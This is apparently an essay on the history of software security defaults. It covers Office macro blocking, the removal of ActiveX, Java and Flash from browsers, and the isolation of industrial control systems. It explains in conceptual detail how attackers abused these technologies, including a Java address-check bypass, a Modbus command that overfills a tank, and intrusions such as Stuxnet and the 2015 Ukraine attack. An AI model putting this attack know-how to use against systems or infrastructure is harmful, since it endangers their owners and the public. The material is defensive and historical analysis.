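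Criminals got past Protected View by persuading readers to turn it off. The document would contain an official-looking picture saying that the reader had to click the button to see an invoice or a court summons. Ducklin describes arrows showing where to click. From 2015 Check Point Research ran a project to detect such pictures automatically and collected hundreds of thousands of malicious documents. The criminals responded by distorting the pictures slightly, so that people could still read the words but text-recognition software could not.

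In March 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a policy for Office 2016 that could block macros in every file from the internet. *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* (2016) reported that 98 per cent of the threats aimed at Office in the email of Microsoft's business customers used macros. In Microsoft's example, an employee follows the instructions in the attacker's picture and leaves Protected View, but sees a notice that his administrator has blocked the macros and no button to enable them. Customers asked for the same policy in Office 2013, and *Office 2013 can now block macros to help prevent infection* (2016) announced it in September.

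But the policy was still off by default six years later, according to Sophos' *At last Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* (2022). People tend to keep the setting they start with, as the experiment with simulated bank accounts showed, and home users have no administrator to change it for them. Check Point Research illustrated this with an invented 17-year-old who has a free antivirus program and no IT department, and whom only Microsoft could protect.

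### How the 2022 block works

On 7 February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block VBA macros in files from the internet by default. In October 2021 it had announced that it would disable the older XL4 macros by default.

Since Office cannot tell a harmful macro from a useful one, the block goes by where the file came from. When a user downloads a file or saves an email attachment, Windows attaches a hidden label called the Mark of the Web. The label holds a number for the file's zone: 0 for the user's own computer, 1 for the local network, 2 for trusted sites, 3 for the internet and 4 for restricted sites. When someone opens a marked file with macros in it, Office goes through these checks in order:

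1. If the file is in a trusted folder, the macros run.
2. If a publisher the computer trusts has signed the macros, they run.
3. If an administrator has set a policy on macros, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled this file's macros before the change, they run.
5. Otherwise Office blocks them.

Before 2022, the last step showed a yellow warning with a button to enable the macros. The warning is now red, and its only button, "Learn More", leads to an article on the dangers of macros. A user who still wants the macros has to save the file, open its properties in Windows and tick a box marked "Unblock". An attacker can put those instructions in a picture too, but they are harder to follow and to justify than an instruction to click one button.

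### The pause in July

The block reached preview users on 12 April and then began to reach ordinary subscribers. On 6 July Vince Hardwick, a user preparing a video about his company's macro toolkit, found that test files he downloaded or emailed to himself showed the old button instead of the red warning. He asked about it in the comments under Microsoft's announcement. No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022) records the reply from Angela Robertson of Microsoft, who said a rollback had started because of feedback and apologised that it had begun before the company told anyone.

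Microsoft's notice to administrators followed on 7 July. BornCity's *Microsoft does not want to block macros in Office by default* (2022) took it to mean that Microsoft had dropped the plan, and Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022) describes widespread dismay among security specialists. By 11 July Microsoft was calling the rollback temporary. On 20 July it told administrators that the rollout would resume, in a notice preserved by cloudscout.one (2022). The only improvement listed in that notice was clearer documentation, for example on how to handle files on a network share or on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files within an organisation.

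Microsoft never said what the complaints were. Ducklin concluded that enough companies relied on macros from outside and were not ready to change how they worked. The new documentation suggests that the block also affected companies that used macros only internally. Office can treat a file on a company's own server as if it came from the internet, for instance when staff reach the server by its numeric address, so the block would have stopped macros in those companies' own spreadsheets. No Longer Set, a blog for Access developers, supported the policy but said Microsoft clearly had not expected the users' "collective rage".

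The block returned for ordinary subscribers from 27 July. Organisations on the monthly business schedule got it on 11 October, and those on the slowest schedule on 10 January 2023. Microsoft extended the block to Publisher in February 2023 and to Project in August 2024. Office on Macs, on phones and in the browser did not change.

### What attackers did next

Proofpoint, a company that sells email security, published figures on 28 July, the day after the block returned. According to Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), criminals' use of VBA and XL4 macros fell by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same months, campaigns that used shortcut files or container files (archives and disk images that hold other files) rose by nearly 175 per cent. Computer Weekly gives approximate counts:

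| Type of attachment | Campaigns, October 2021 | Campaigns, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| VBA macros | just under 70 | just over 21 |
| Container and shortcut files | about 70 | close to 200 |
| Shortcut files alone | fewer than 10 | just over 70 |

Proofpoint's 1,675 per cent increase for shortcut files may reflect a small starting number, since a rise from 4 campaigns to 71 would produce it. The container and shortcut files gained more campaigns than VBA lost. The two groups overlap, because a container can hold a document with macros, but nothing in the table suggests that criminals were sending less malware overall.

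Containers were popular because they bypassed the Mark of the Web. Windows marked the container when it arrived but not the document inside, so a user who took the document out saw the old yellow warning and its button. Criminals could also put a shortcut or a program in the container instead of a document.

Most of this happened before the new default could have caused it. In June 2022 many users did not have the block yet, and large organisations on the slower schedules would not get it for months. Proofpoint's Sherrod DeGrippo told Computer Weekly that criminals had started working on ways round the block when Microsoft announced it, which is also why she thought the July pause made no difference. That is plausible, but the 66 per cent figure should be treated with caution. It compares two single months, and XL4 macros jumped in March, between the two, probably because of one group, the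 senders of the Emotet malware. Proofpoint also counts only campaigns that its researchers have analysed, and as a security company it has a commercial interest in telling customers that the threat has moved to something new.

Later data from IBM (2024), which also sells security services, shows a decline in malicious macros too. IBM found 93 per cent less spam with malicious VBA documents in 2023 than in 2022, and almost none after late March 2023. By then the new default had reached every update schedule for the main Office programs.

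The techniques that replaced macros did not last as long. A Microsoft update in November 2022 made disk images less attractive to criminals, and leading groups largely dropped them, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023). Around the turn of the year, criminals turned to OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. Proofpoint (2023) describes notebooks with a harmful file hidden under a picture of a button. The victim double-clicked the button and then dismissed a warning, much as in macro attacks. Microsoft blocked dangerous file types inside OneNote in April 2023, and IBM saw very little of the technique after March. HTML smuggling, in which a web page attached to an email assembles malware inside the victim's browser, rose and fell over about a year. One group that had relied almost entirely on macros tried as many as six methods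 in one month.

Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* (2023) reports Proofpoint's view that no reliable substitute for macros had emerged, and that a little extra friction had been enough to force the change. But IBM reported that in 2023 criminals were settling on links, either in the email itself or in an attached PDF, and no company can block every email that contains a link or a PDF. Criminals also went back to a bug in Office's equation editor that Microsoft had patched in November 2017. It became the most common exploit in IBM's spam data because so many computers still lacked the patch. The block clearly made one method unprofitable. But none of these figures measures how many people were infected, so it may have reduced the total harm by much less than 93 per cent.

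### Why it took 27 years

Microsoft had the technology to block outside macros at least six years before it did so by default. A 2016 policy blocked the same macros in the same files as the 2022 default, but administrators had to turn it on, so firms that depended on outside macros could leave it off. Making it the default disrupted those firms, and Microsoft stopped the rollout within three months because they complained. Microsoft had to deal with complaints about broken spreadsheets but not with most of the losses from macro malware, which fell on the victims.

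Dependence on macros explains only part of the delay. If Check Point Research is right that macro malware nearly disappeared in the 2000s, Microsoft had little reason to tighten the default then, and the looser settings of Office 2007 were a reasonable tradeoff. But macro malware returned in the early 2010s, and the delay of about a decade after that is hard to excuse.

The fix was narrower than the complaints might suggest. VBA remains part of Office, and a macro written and used within the same company normally runs as before. Users can no longer open a file from outside and run its macros with one click, but firms that need to do this can sign their macros or set up a trusted folder. Microsoft advises using such folders sparingly, because Office does not check macros there, and anyone who can save a file in the folder can run code on the computers of people who open that file.

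## Browser plug-ins: permission prompts, then removal

From the mid-1990s, visiting a web page could run a stranger's program, much as opening a document could run a macro. Early browsers showed little besides text and pictures, so people who built websites used *plug-ins* to add animation, chat and video. A plug-in is separate software that a browser loads to run content it cannot handle itself.

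Sun Microsystems released Java in 1995, and browsers could soon run small Java programs, called applets, inside a page. Microsoft promoted an alternative, ActiveX, which let a page use pieces of Windows software called controls. Adobe's Flash played much of the web's video and many of its games. Attackers abused all three for years, and Chrome now runs none of them.

### Signatures and sandboxes

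An ActiveX control was in effect a plug-in that the browser downloaded and installed when a page needed it, as O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode* explains. CERT Coordination Center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000) says that a control could do anything on the computer that the user could do, with no sandbox to restrict it. The report came out of a meeting of 20 invited experts, one of them from Microsoft.

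Microsoft's safeguard was a system of digital signatures called Authenticode. A publisher's signature on a control showed who had made the control and that nobody had altered it since it was signed. Wingfield (1997), in *ActiveX used as hacking tool*, called this a system of accountability. If a control did damage, the victim could find out who had published it and take them to court.

With Java applets, by contrast, the user did not need to know who had written the code, because the browser ran it in a sandbox. *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) describes the rules in Netscape's browser. An applet could not read or write files on the user's disk, and it could open network connections only to the server it came from. A component called the security manager checked each request. The Java language was supposed to prevent tampering with the security manager, such as an applet making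 up a memory address and writing to it.

Felten later wrote on a slide that the risk with Java was hostile code breaking out of the sandbox, while the risk with ActiveX was a user trusting too many programs.

Hopwood (1997), in *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security*, asked whether either system would be secure if its makers fixed every bug. ActiveX plainly would not be, because a control could wipe the disk using the powers Microsoft gave it, and that flaw remained unfixed. Java would come much closer, because an escape from its sandbox was usually a mistake that Sun could patch, although new mistakes kept appearing.

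### How ActiveX and Java failed

In 1996 a programmer named McLain wrote an ActiveX control called Exploder, which shut down the visitor's computer after a ten-second countdown. According to the technology writer Simson Garfinkel, McLain obtained a publisher's key and used it to sign the control, and Internet Explorer then let it run. Garfinkel thought it was theoretically impossible to remove such problems from ActiveX.

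On 28 January 1997 the Chaos Computer Club, a group of hackers from Hamburg, demonstrated an unsigned control on German television. The control looked for Quicken, a popular personal finance program that could also send payments. If it found Quicken, it added a transfer to the payments already waiting there, according to a Berlin newspaper report relayed in *Electronic Funds Transfer without stealing PIN/TAN* (Weber-Wulff, 1997). The money left the account the next time the customer connected to the bank, so the thief never needed the customer's PIN.

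Internet Explorer warned users about unsigned controls, but Wingfield noted that lazy or frustrated users would accept them anyway, much as Office users clicked through macro warnings. Microsoft's product manager said the lesson was that "you cannot take candy from strangers", and the company promised an educational campaign. American Banker's *Internet Banking Hits Another Security Snag* reported that some observers wanted more than verbal cautions.

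Accountability was a weak protection even when the publisher had signed the control. O'Reilly gives the example of a control that secretly turns on the computer's microphone or searches the disk for credit card numbers. The victim sees no damage, so nobody checks who signed the control.

Openly malicious controls were rare. The CERT workshop worried much more about attackers misusing legitimate ones. A script on any web page could call an installed control if its developer had marked it "safe for scripting". Tech Monitor pointed out that this mark covered every page on the web, so the developer had to anticipate everything a hacker might try. Signatures made the problem worse because they remained valid after somebody found a weakness in a control. An attacker could offer the old version from his own page, and the victim would see the name of a company he trusted. The workshop also found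 that developers could not always repair a control, because some functions had no secure version.

eWeek's *The Lame Blame of ActiveX*, an opinion column, took the opposite side. Its writer had watched the Exploder demonstration and recalled that the test computer showed all the usual warnings first. He saw a striking lack of evidence that ActiveX was unsafe. On hostile controls the workshop broadly agreed with him, but he too conceded that publishers, Microsoft among them, had wrongly marked some dangerous controls as safe. Nor did the workshop tell organisations to ban ActiveX. It found the technology useful enough that they should manage the risk instead of avoiding it.

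Java's early failures were more technical. The rule that an applet could connect only to its home server is a good example, because the rule was sound and the check was not. Dean and colleagues describe the check in three steps:

1. The browser looked up the numeric addresses of the server that the applet came from.
2. It looked up the numeric addresses of the machine that the applet wanted to contact.
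3. If any address appeared in both lists, it allowed the connection.

The applet chose the name in step 2, and its author could run the server that answered lookups for that name. That server could return two addresses, one for the server the applet came from and one for the machine the author wanted to attack. The first address produced a match, and the applet could then connect to the second. If the victim was inside a company network, the applet could attack machines that the firewall hid from outsiders. Sun and Netscape patched the check, but another flaw the researchers had found reopened the hole. In his slides, Felten blames complexity for most of Java's trouble and adds that new features generally bring new bugs.

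### Permission prompts

Microsoft's first big restriction came with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP in August 2004. Until then, when a page tried to install a control, the user had to answer a dialogue box. Internet Explorer now put the offer in an Information Bar, a strip above the page that users could ignore without installing anything (Andersen and Abella 2004, *Part 5* of Microsoft's guide to the update). It also refused unsigned controls by default and let users permanently block a publisher. Office 2007 used much the same design for macros.

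The change broke some websites. Visitors might never see the offer to install a control if the page sent them elsewhere or closed the window while waiting for it. Small Business Computing told site owners to expect to rewrite code (*Network Security Fix Breaks Some Websites*, 2004). Controls from publishers the user had already chosen to trust installed as before.

Internet Explorer 7 extended the idea to controls that were already on the computer. It switched most of them off until the user agreed to run them on a particular page, although Microsoft's *ActiveX Security* exempted some commonly used ones. (Between 2006 and 2008 users also had to click a control before they could use it, but that was not a security measure. Microsoft's *Information for Developers about Internet Explorer* (2008) dropped the step once the company had acquired some technology licences.)

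Java got much harsher treatment. CISA's *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability*, an alert issued by the US government's computer emergency team on 10 January 2013, described a flaw that let an applet grant itself permission to run any code. Criminals were already using it. Oracle, which owned Java by then, released a fix within days. On 14 January, CISA's *CERT Releases Oracle Java 7 Security Advisory* (2013) still recommended temporarily disabling Java in browsers because of the number and severity of its flaws, and predicted that attackers would find more. When they did, later that year, the CERT Coordination Center told people to keep Java disabled even after updating, unless they absolutely needed it.

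That advice treated a long run of patchable bugs as an unfixed flaw, which seems reasonable when another bug is almost certain to follow. Oracle's fix also made Java ask users before running applets without a trusted signature. After 17 years of relying on its sandbox, Java had started asking users to judge publishers, as ActiveX did.

### Chrome drops the old plug-ins

Browser makers then introduced *click-to-play*, which stops a plug-in from running until the user clicks on it. By September 2013, Mozilla planned to apply it in Firefox to every plug-in except the current version of Flash. Google went further that month, announcing in the Chromium Blog post *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013) that Chrome would stop supporting NPAPI, the Netscape-era interface through which most plug-ins connected to the browser. Google called NPAPI a leading cause of hangs, crashes and security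 incidents. Phones already did not support it.

Google removed it in stages. In January 2014 Chrome began to block these plug-ins by default, except for a short list of popular ones. A year later it dropped the list. In April 2015 it switched the interface off, with an override for companies and advanced users, and in September 2015 it took the override away. The original plan had been to finish by the end of 2014. Schuh (2014), in *The Final Countdown for NPAPI*, gives the share of Chrome users who launched each plug-in in a month, and the last column is calculated from those shares:

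| Plug-in | September 2013 | October 2014 | Fall in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Unity | 9.1% | 1.9% | 79% |
| Java | 8.9% | 3.7% | 58% |
| Facebook | 6% | 3% | 50% |
| Silverlight | 15% | 11% | 27% |
| Google Talk | 8.7% | 7% | 20% |

When these counts began, Chrome already blocked Java for security reasons, and eight months had passed since the government's advice. Almost one user in eleven still clicked past the block to launch it that month. Java use then fell by more than half in a year. Silverlight, Microsoft's rival to Flash, lost only about a quarter of its users, and Google removed support for it while one user in nine still used it occasionally.

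Some of those people had no good alternative. Chrome dropped the interface first on Linux, in 2014. In the discussion *Chrome for Linux planning to drop NPAPI support as soon as April*, a Mexican user who gave up Chrome complained that he now needed Windows and Internet Explorer to pay his taxes. Paul Kinlan, writing about the same period, thought that removal had moved users to other browsers or back to ordinary installed programs. The game Quake Live, for example, left the browser and became an installed program. An installed program can usually do anything the user can, so for some activities removing plug-ins did not reduce the risk.

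### Why Apple kept Flash off the iPhone

Flash survived Google's removal of plug-ins because Chrome ran it through a newer interface, inside a sandbox. Its use had been declining elsewhere since Apple refused to allow it on the iPhone.

Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, explained the refusal in an open letter of April 2010, which iClarified's *Steve Jobs Posts Thoughts on Flash* (2010) reproduces in full. He gave six reasons:

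- Adobe alone controlled Flash, whereas the web should run on open standards.
- Most web video was also available in a format that iPhones could play.
- Flash was unreliable, insecure and slow on phones. It was the main reason Macs crashed, and the security company Symantec had given it one of the worst records of 2009.
- It drained the battery. An iPhone could play video for up to 10 hours with its built-in decoder but for less than 5 when software did the decoding, as most Flash sites required.
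- Its menus often opened when a mouse pointer passed over them, and a touch screen has no pointer.
- If developers wrote iPhone apps with Adobe's tools, Apple would depend on Adobe to support each new feature.

Jobs called the last reason the most important and gave security about one sentence in the letter. He may have cared about it more in private. One former Apple manager, Bob Burrough, recalled to Cult of Mac that the company had looked into putting Flash on the iPhone but that Jobs did not believe Adobe would deal with its security problems. Adobe blamed the crashes on Apple's software and said that Apple wanted to protect its App Store.

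In a comment on Jobs's letter about Flash, one reader wrote that he could accept all of Jobs's points and would still rather have Flash, because so many popular sites did not work on his phone. He had no way to get it. Apple was refusing Flash on a new kind of device, so nobody lost anything that had worked there before, which made the refusal much easier to sustain than removing a plug-in from desktop computers.

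Adobe abandoned Flash for phones in 2011. From then on, any site that used Flash also had to offer an alternative for mobile visitors, according to Digital Trends' *Flash will become click-to-play on Chrome later this year, Google says*.

### The end of Flash on the desktop

On desktop computers, Flash's security problem grew worse while the alternatives improved. eWeek's *Google to Phase Out Flash Player Support in Chrome* reports 314 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2015, nearly 40 per cent of all those found in Flash up to then. More than eight in ten allowed an attacker to run code. In 2016 Google had to build a separate delivery system to send out Adobe's monthly updates without rebuilding Chrome each time.

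Chromium's *Flash Roadmap* describes how Chrome restricted Flash in small steps. In September 2015, Chrome began pausing small Flash items outside the main part of a page, which users could click to start. From December 2016, it defaulted to HTML5, the newer web standard that lets browsers play video and animation without a plug-in. Sites could no longer detect Flash in Chrome unless the user had allowed it there, so sites with both versions sent the HTML5 one.

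Chrome asked for permission only on sites that needed Flash, and at first only on those the user hardly ever visited, so most people first saw the prompt on sites where the answer mattered least to them. It scored each site by how much the user engaged with it and asked on those under a cutoff, which rose from 1 in January 2017 to 100 in October, when the prompt covered every site that used Flash. From 2018 Chrome cleared the permission whenever it restarted, and in July 2019 it turned Flash off by default.

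On 25 July 2017, Adobe's *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* announced that the company would stop updating and distributing Flash Player at the end of 2020, giving customers almost three and a half years to move their games, lessons and videos. Adobe kept to the date, and in January 2021 Chrome blocked Flash and then removed it. Companies that still needed Flash could buy support from another firm, Harman.

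Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome* reports that 80 per cent of desktop Chrome users visited a site with Flash each day in 2014, compared with 17 per cent in July 2017. By early 2018 the figure was under 8 per cent, according to a talk by Google's Parisa Tabriz quoted in The Loop's *Flash usage declines from 80% in 2014 to under 8% today* (2018).

These numbers count everyone who came across at least one page with Flash content in a day, according to Chromium's *Flash Usage Trends*, whether or not they wanted Flash. Advertisers used Flash items of five pixels by five to check whether an ad was on the screen, and a user who came across one of those presumably counted too. Chrome's own changes also pushed the figure down. The last fall, from 17 per cent to under 8, happened in the months when Chrome extended its prompt to all sites. It is harder to say how much of the earlier fall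 came from websites that dropped Flash on their own, but they must have had a strong reason to do so, since phones could not show it.

### Security and the other causes

Almost nobody who ended Flash gave security as the main reason. Adobe's announcement says that open standards had matured enough to do most of what plug-ins did, and it does not mention attacks. In *Intent to implement*, the proposal that made HTML5 Chrome's default, Anthony LaForge (2016) wrote that the change reflected HTML5's maturity and gave faster loading and lower power use as its advantages. Google's farewell to Flash also puts speed and power use ahead of safety, although Fortune (2016) quotes LaForge listing "improved security" first.

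The timing supports Adobe's stated reasons, although the company also had an interest in not publicizing 314 vulnerabilities. Flash already had a terrible security record in 2009, and browser makers kept it for another decade. Until HTML5 could play video, a browser that dropped Flash would have been unable to show a large part of the web and would probably have lost many users to competitors.

Java is the counterexample, because nothing had replaced applets when the US government told people to switch them off, and few people seem to have missed them. Under the decision rule, even a small expected loss outweighed the benefit b of Java in the browser, which was close to zero for most users because they rarely visited a site that needed it. For Flash, b was large until another technology could supply the same videos and games. The security risk was enough reason for a gatekeeper to remove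 a plug-in once hardly anyone used it or something else did its job.

Restrictions on Flash also helped create its replacement. Jobs told Flash sites to convert their video to the format that iPhones could play, and sites that wanted iPhone visitors had to do so. Google stopped accepting Flash display ads from January 2017 and moved its advertisers to HTML5. By the time Chrome removed Flash, many sites had already replaced it.

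The flawed plug-ins disappeared without any visible loss to the web as a whole. People still watched video, played games and used applications in their browsers, more easily than before, and millions of them probably never noticed which technology was running.

### South Korea's long dependence on ActiveX

Removal took far longer in South Korea, where the government had written one technology into its rules. Wladimir Palant, a security researcher, traces the situation to the 1990s in *South Korea's online security dead end* (2023), though he admits that he does not fully understand the history. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so South Korea developed its own. The restrictions ended, but distrust of American security technology seems to have remained, and banks kept adding their own layers on top of the standard encryption in every browser. To bank online, customers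 had to install special programs that used ActiveX, which worked only in Internet Explorer.

A 1999 law introduced public certificates, digital files that proved a customer's identity. Six government-recognised agencies issued them, and the software that handled them ran on ActiveX. Regulators made the certificates compulsory for internet banking in 2002 and for online share trading in 2003. Customers who disliked the risk could not choose a safer bank, because all banks had to follow the same rules. In 2003 campaigners promised to open accounts worth 10 billion won at banks that would serve people without Windows or Internet Explorer.

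South Korea's rules loosened slowly. Internet Explorer kept its virtual monopoly after the Financial Services Commission allowed other software for banking and shopping on 1 July 2010, though *S.Korea ends Microsoft's online shopping monopoly* (2010) described the change as the monopoly's end. Chromium Blog's *NPAPI plug-ins in Windows 8 Metro mode* (2012) mentions that Microsoft itself had left ActiveX out of the new-style browser in Windows 8, yet Korean shops went on requiring it.

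In 2014 foreign fans of the television drama *My Love from the Star* tried to buy the coat its heroine wore and gave up because of ActiveX and the certificates, according to Asia Economy's *Year-end Tax Settlement with Fingerprint Recognition?*. This finally embarrassed the government into acting. The commission stopped requiring certificates for online shopping, and the requirement for internet banking ended in 2015. But the certificates still had a higher legal status than any private alternative, so the inconvenience continued, according to the same article. In December 2017 the government decided to remove ActiveX from its tax website, but taxpayers then had to install an ordinary .exe program, which has the same powers over the computer.

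A revised law ended the certificates' special status on 10 December 2020, three weeks before the end of Flash. The banks' replacement used HTML5 and needed no plug-in, according to Asia Economy's *D-7 to Abolish Public Certification*. Private companies could now compete, and two of them, KakaoPay and Toss, had issued more than 20 million certificates. Major banks still avoided these because they feared liability for a security incident, according to Kim's *Banking Sector's 'Certificate Push and Pull' Leaves Consumer Choice Expansion*.

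South Korea was one of the most connected countries in the world throughout this period, with 25 fixed broadband subscriptions for every 100 people by 2005. Koreans used the internet even though ActiveX was insecure and inconvenient, but their reliance on ActiveX kept them on Internet Explorer. The safer substitute existed for years before they could use it, because a bank that adopted it early would have gained little and might have broken the rules.

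### JavaScript, the code that stayed

JavaScript is also code from strangers. Almost every website sends some, and the browser runs it without asking permission. Nobody has seriously tried to remove it, though by the reasoning that applied to ActiveX it ought to be a disaster.

A script in the browser has very little power and cannot read the user's files or start other programs. The *same-origin policy* stops one website from reading another's data, which keeps a script on a gossip page away from the bank account open in the next window. The CERT workshop listed ActiveX as a way for scripts to escape such limits in Internet Explorer, so removing ActiveX also made JavaScript safer.

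An attacker can get around this confinement with *cross-site scripting*, which places his own script in a page on somebody else's site, for example through a comment form, so that the browser treats it as that site's code. The workshop thought people still understood this attack poorly in 2000. The same-origin policy also no longer works as a barrier when an AI agent reads several sites and carries what it has read from one to another. For ordinary scripts, the policy has worked well enough that people shop and bank in browsers that run strangers' code.

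A sandbox alone would not have been enough to save JavaScript, since Java had one from the start and Chrome was sandboxing Flash by 2012. But other companies wrote those plug-ins, so browser makers could only wait for patches or block the plug-ins. Browser makers write their own JavaScript engines, so with each new version of the browser they can fix bugs or remove features that attackers have abused. JavaScript was also one of the open standards that Jobs wanted in place of Flash, and the pages that replaced the plug-ins could not have run without it.

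## Industrial control systems: isolation in place of repair

An *industrial control system* consists of the computers and networks that run physical equipment such as power grids, water works and factories. Operators can't drop these systems the way browser makers dropped Flash, which HTML5 could replace. Many of the computers carry out any correctly formatted command they receive, whoever sent it. Operators have mostly left this weakness unfixed and tried instead to keep outsiders from reaching the computers.

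### Why a controller carries out any command

The computer closest to the machinery is usually a *programmable logic controller* (PLC), a small, sturdy device that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors. Operators send it commands from a screen elsewhere in the plant. Modbus, one of the most common protocols for these messages, dates from 1979, when the manufacturer Modicon published it for its own controllers. A Modbus command that changes a setting contains little more than this:

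- the number of the device that should act on it
- a function code, such as 6 for changing one stored value
- the number of the register where the controller keeps that value
- the new value

Suppose a controller stops a pump when the water in a tank reaches the level stored in register 40. A Modbus message with code 6, the number 40 and a much higher level will keep the pump running until the tank overflows. The message has no field for a password or signature, so nothing in it distinguishes an operator's command from an attacker's. Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* notes that Modbus also lacks encryption, and advises owners to put any device that uses it behind a firewall.

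The design was reasonable in 1979 because anyone who sent a message had to be connected to the plant's own cable. The weakness mattered once companies began sending the same messages over office networks and the internet.

Vendors cannot simply patch controllers to require a password, because the controllers could then not communicate with older equipment that has no way of supplying one. The organisation that maintains Modbus published a secure version in 2018, but it works only if the devices at both ends support it, and owners keep these devices for decades. Many owners also do not install the patches that do exist. The US Environmental Protection Agency told water utilities that most of them do not regularly patch or update their control systems (EPA, 2024).

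### Two tests of the design

In 2011 researchers found serious weaknesses in a Siemens controller, and some specialists thought it unfair to single out Siemens when every maker's devices were probably as bad. Dale Peterson's *PLC Security* describes how his consultancy, Digital Bond, set up Project Basecamp to test other makers' devices. Six researchers examined six controllers and similar devices, and presented the results in January 2012. Peterson lists backdoors, badly stored passwords and ways to replace both a controller's program and its built-in software. A government alert, CISA's *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors*, named GE, Koyo, Rockwell, Schneider and Schweitzer as the main vendors affected. The researchers had not warned the vendors first, and they released working attack code for the GE device.

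Peterson hoped the publicity would force owners to fix or replace insecure controllers in critical infrastructure. A week later he was asking where the outrage was, according to *2012 Articles* (2012), the archive of his blog.

Ten years later, the security company Forescout's OT:ICEFALL study found 56 vulnerabilities in up to 26 device models from 10 vendors (Vumetric, *Researchers Disclose 56 Vulnerabilities Impacting OT Devices from 10 Vendors*, 2022). The total later rose to 61 vulnerabilities and 13 vendors, whose products Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* describes as common in power, water, oil and gas, nuclear and other industries. CISA (2022) sorted the original 56 into four groups: insecure protocols for programming the devices, weak encryption or broken login checks, insecure software updates, and ordinary functions that let an attacker run code.

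Vendors could repair some of these flaws, such as a broken login check, at least in new models. Industrial Cyber's *Vedere Labs identifies OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities caused by insecure-by-design practices across OT environments* reports that only nine of the 56 involved protocols with no authentication, which Forescout called the prime examples of insecure design. The last of CISA's groups is also part of the design, because a controller has to accept new programs from engineers. Forescout expected many of the weaknesses to stay unpatched for a long time because they affected the devices' core functions. Neither project took a random sample, so their results can't establish what share of the world's controllers has the problem. But both projects, ten years apart, found it in several vendors' products.

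### What isolation costs

The simplest protection is to disconnect the controller from the internet. EPA tells utilities to do this wherever possible, and to add firewalls, logging and a second login factor where they need a connection to manage a remote site. Disconnecting takes staff time because many controllers are in unstaffed pump houses, substations and well sites, and without a connection somebody has to drive there to check a reading or restart a pump.

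Larger plants usually divide their networks into layers, following a scheme called the Purdue Model. Sensors and controllers are at the bottom, operators' screens and site-wide systems are above them, and the company's office network is at the top. A buffer zone lets the office and the plant exchange data without connecting directly. An attacker who takes over an office computer has to get through several barriers to reach a valve. Discussing a 2026 report by the security company Dragos, the training institute SANS says that the same kinds of intrusion were slower and easier to manage in well-structured networks.

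Layered defences need people to maintain the barriers and watch the traffic, and few companies watch it closely. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that only 20 per cent of the 330 professionals surveyed had full visibility of threats in site-wide systems, and only 10 per cent had it at the level of the operators' screens.

A stricter version is the one-way link, often called a data diode. The plant's side has a light transmitter and the office side has only a receiver, so production figures can leave the plant but no message can travel back. Because this protection is physical, a stolen password cannot get around it. However, most network software expects a reply to what it sends, so the owner has to buy special software for both ends. The manufacturer's engineers also cannot repair anything remotely, and staff have to carry updates in by hand.

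A *gateway* lets an engineer work remotely while keeping unauthenticated commands inside the plant. The engineer logs in to an intermediate computer and sees only a picture of the control screen. This keeps most of the convenience of remote access, but an attacker who steals the engineer's login sees the same picture and can press the same buttons. Makers of AI agents use a related kind of isolation.

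### Rules that require isolation

Regulators have made some of these measures compulsory. In 2008, US regulators first approved the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's security standards for the high-voltage grid. The standards require utilities to identify the computers on which the grid depends, put the important ones behind a guarded network boundary, and route remote users through an intermediate computer that checks more than a password. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards mostly exclude the local networks that deliver power to homes.

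The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission went further in 2009 by requiring every nuclear plant to protect its safety, security and emergency computers from cyberattack under a plan that the commission approves and inspects. Its guidance describes nested levels, with data flowing only outwards from the innermost ones, as it does over a one-way link.

Complying with the rules costs money for equipment, staff and extensive record-keeping. In Christopher's survey, 58 per cent of respondents had at least one site under compulsory security rules, and 26 per cent of those reported a possible violation. Organisations with fewer than ten regulated sites accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the possible violations, which suggests that small operators find the rules hardest to follow.

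Christopher also found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and safety risks. The numbers are too small to make this a strong argument for regulation. With 330 respondents and an incident rate of 22 per cent, the survey covers at most about 73 organisations with an incident. Of the incidents, 13 per cent caused financial loss or a data compromise and 8 per cent put safety or reliability at risk, so the comparison rests on about ten cases of the first kind and six of the second.

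### How the isolation held up

The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, got into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection. It probably arrived on USB sticks or a contractor's computer. It looked for particular Siemens controllers, changed the speed of the centrifuges and showed operators normal readings while the machines broke. It probably destroyed about a thousand of them. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. The isolation failed, but getting past it took detailed knowledge of the plant and several previously unknown Windows bugs, which few attackers could have obtained.

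The attack that cut power in Ukraine in December 2015 began months earlier with emailed Office documents, whose macros installed malicious software on electricity companies' office computers. The companies had separated their office and control networks, but employees could log in to the control network remotely without a second login factor. The attackers collected employees' passwords and logged in the same way. They then used the operators' own screens to open circuit breakers, and about 225,000 customers of three regional companies lost power for up to six hours. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

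The water works that were attacked often had not isolated their controllers from the internet. On 25 November 2023 hackers attacked the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, which used controllers from the Israeli company Unitronics. They reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line. Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems* links the attack to CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian group, and calls it part of a global and probably opportunistic campaign. The group was looking for Unitronics controllers on the open internet, and many still had the manufacturer's default password.

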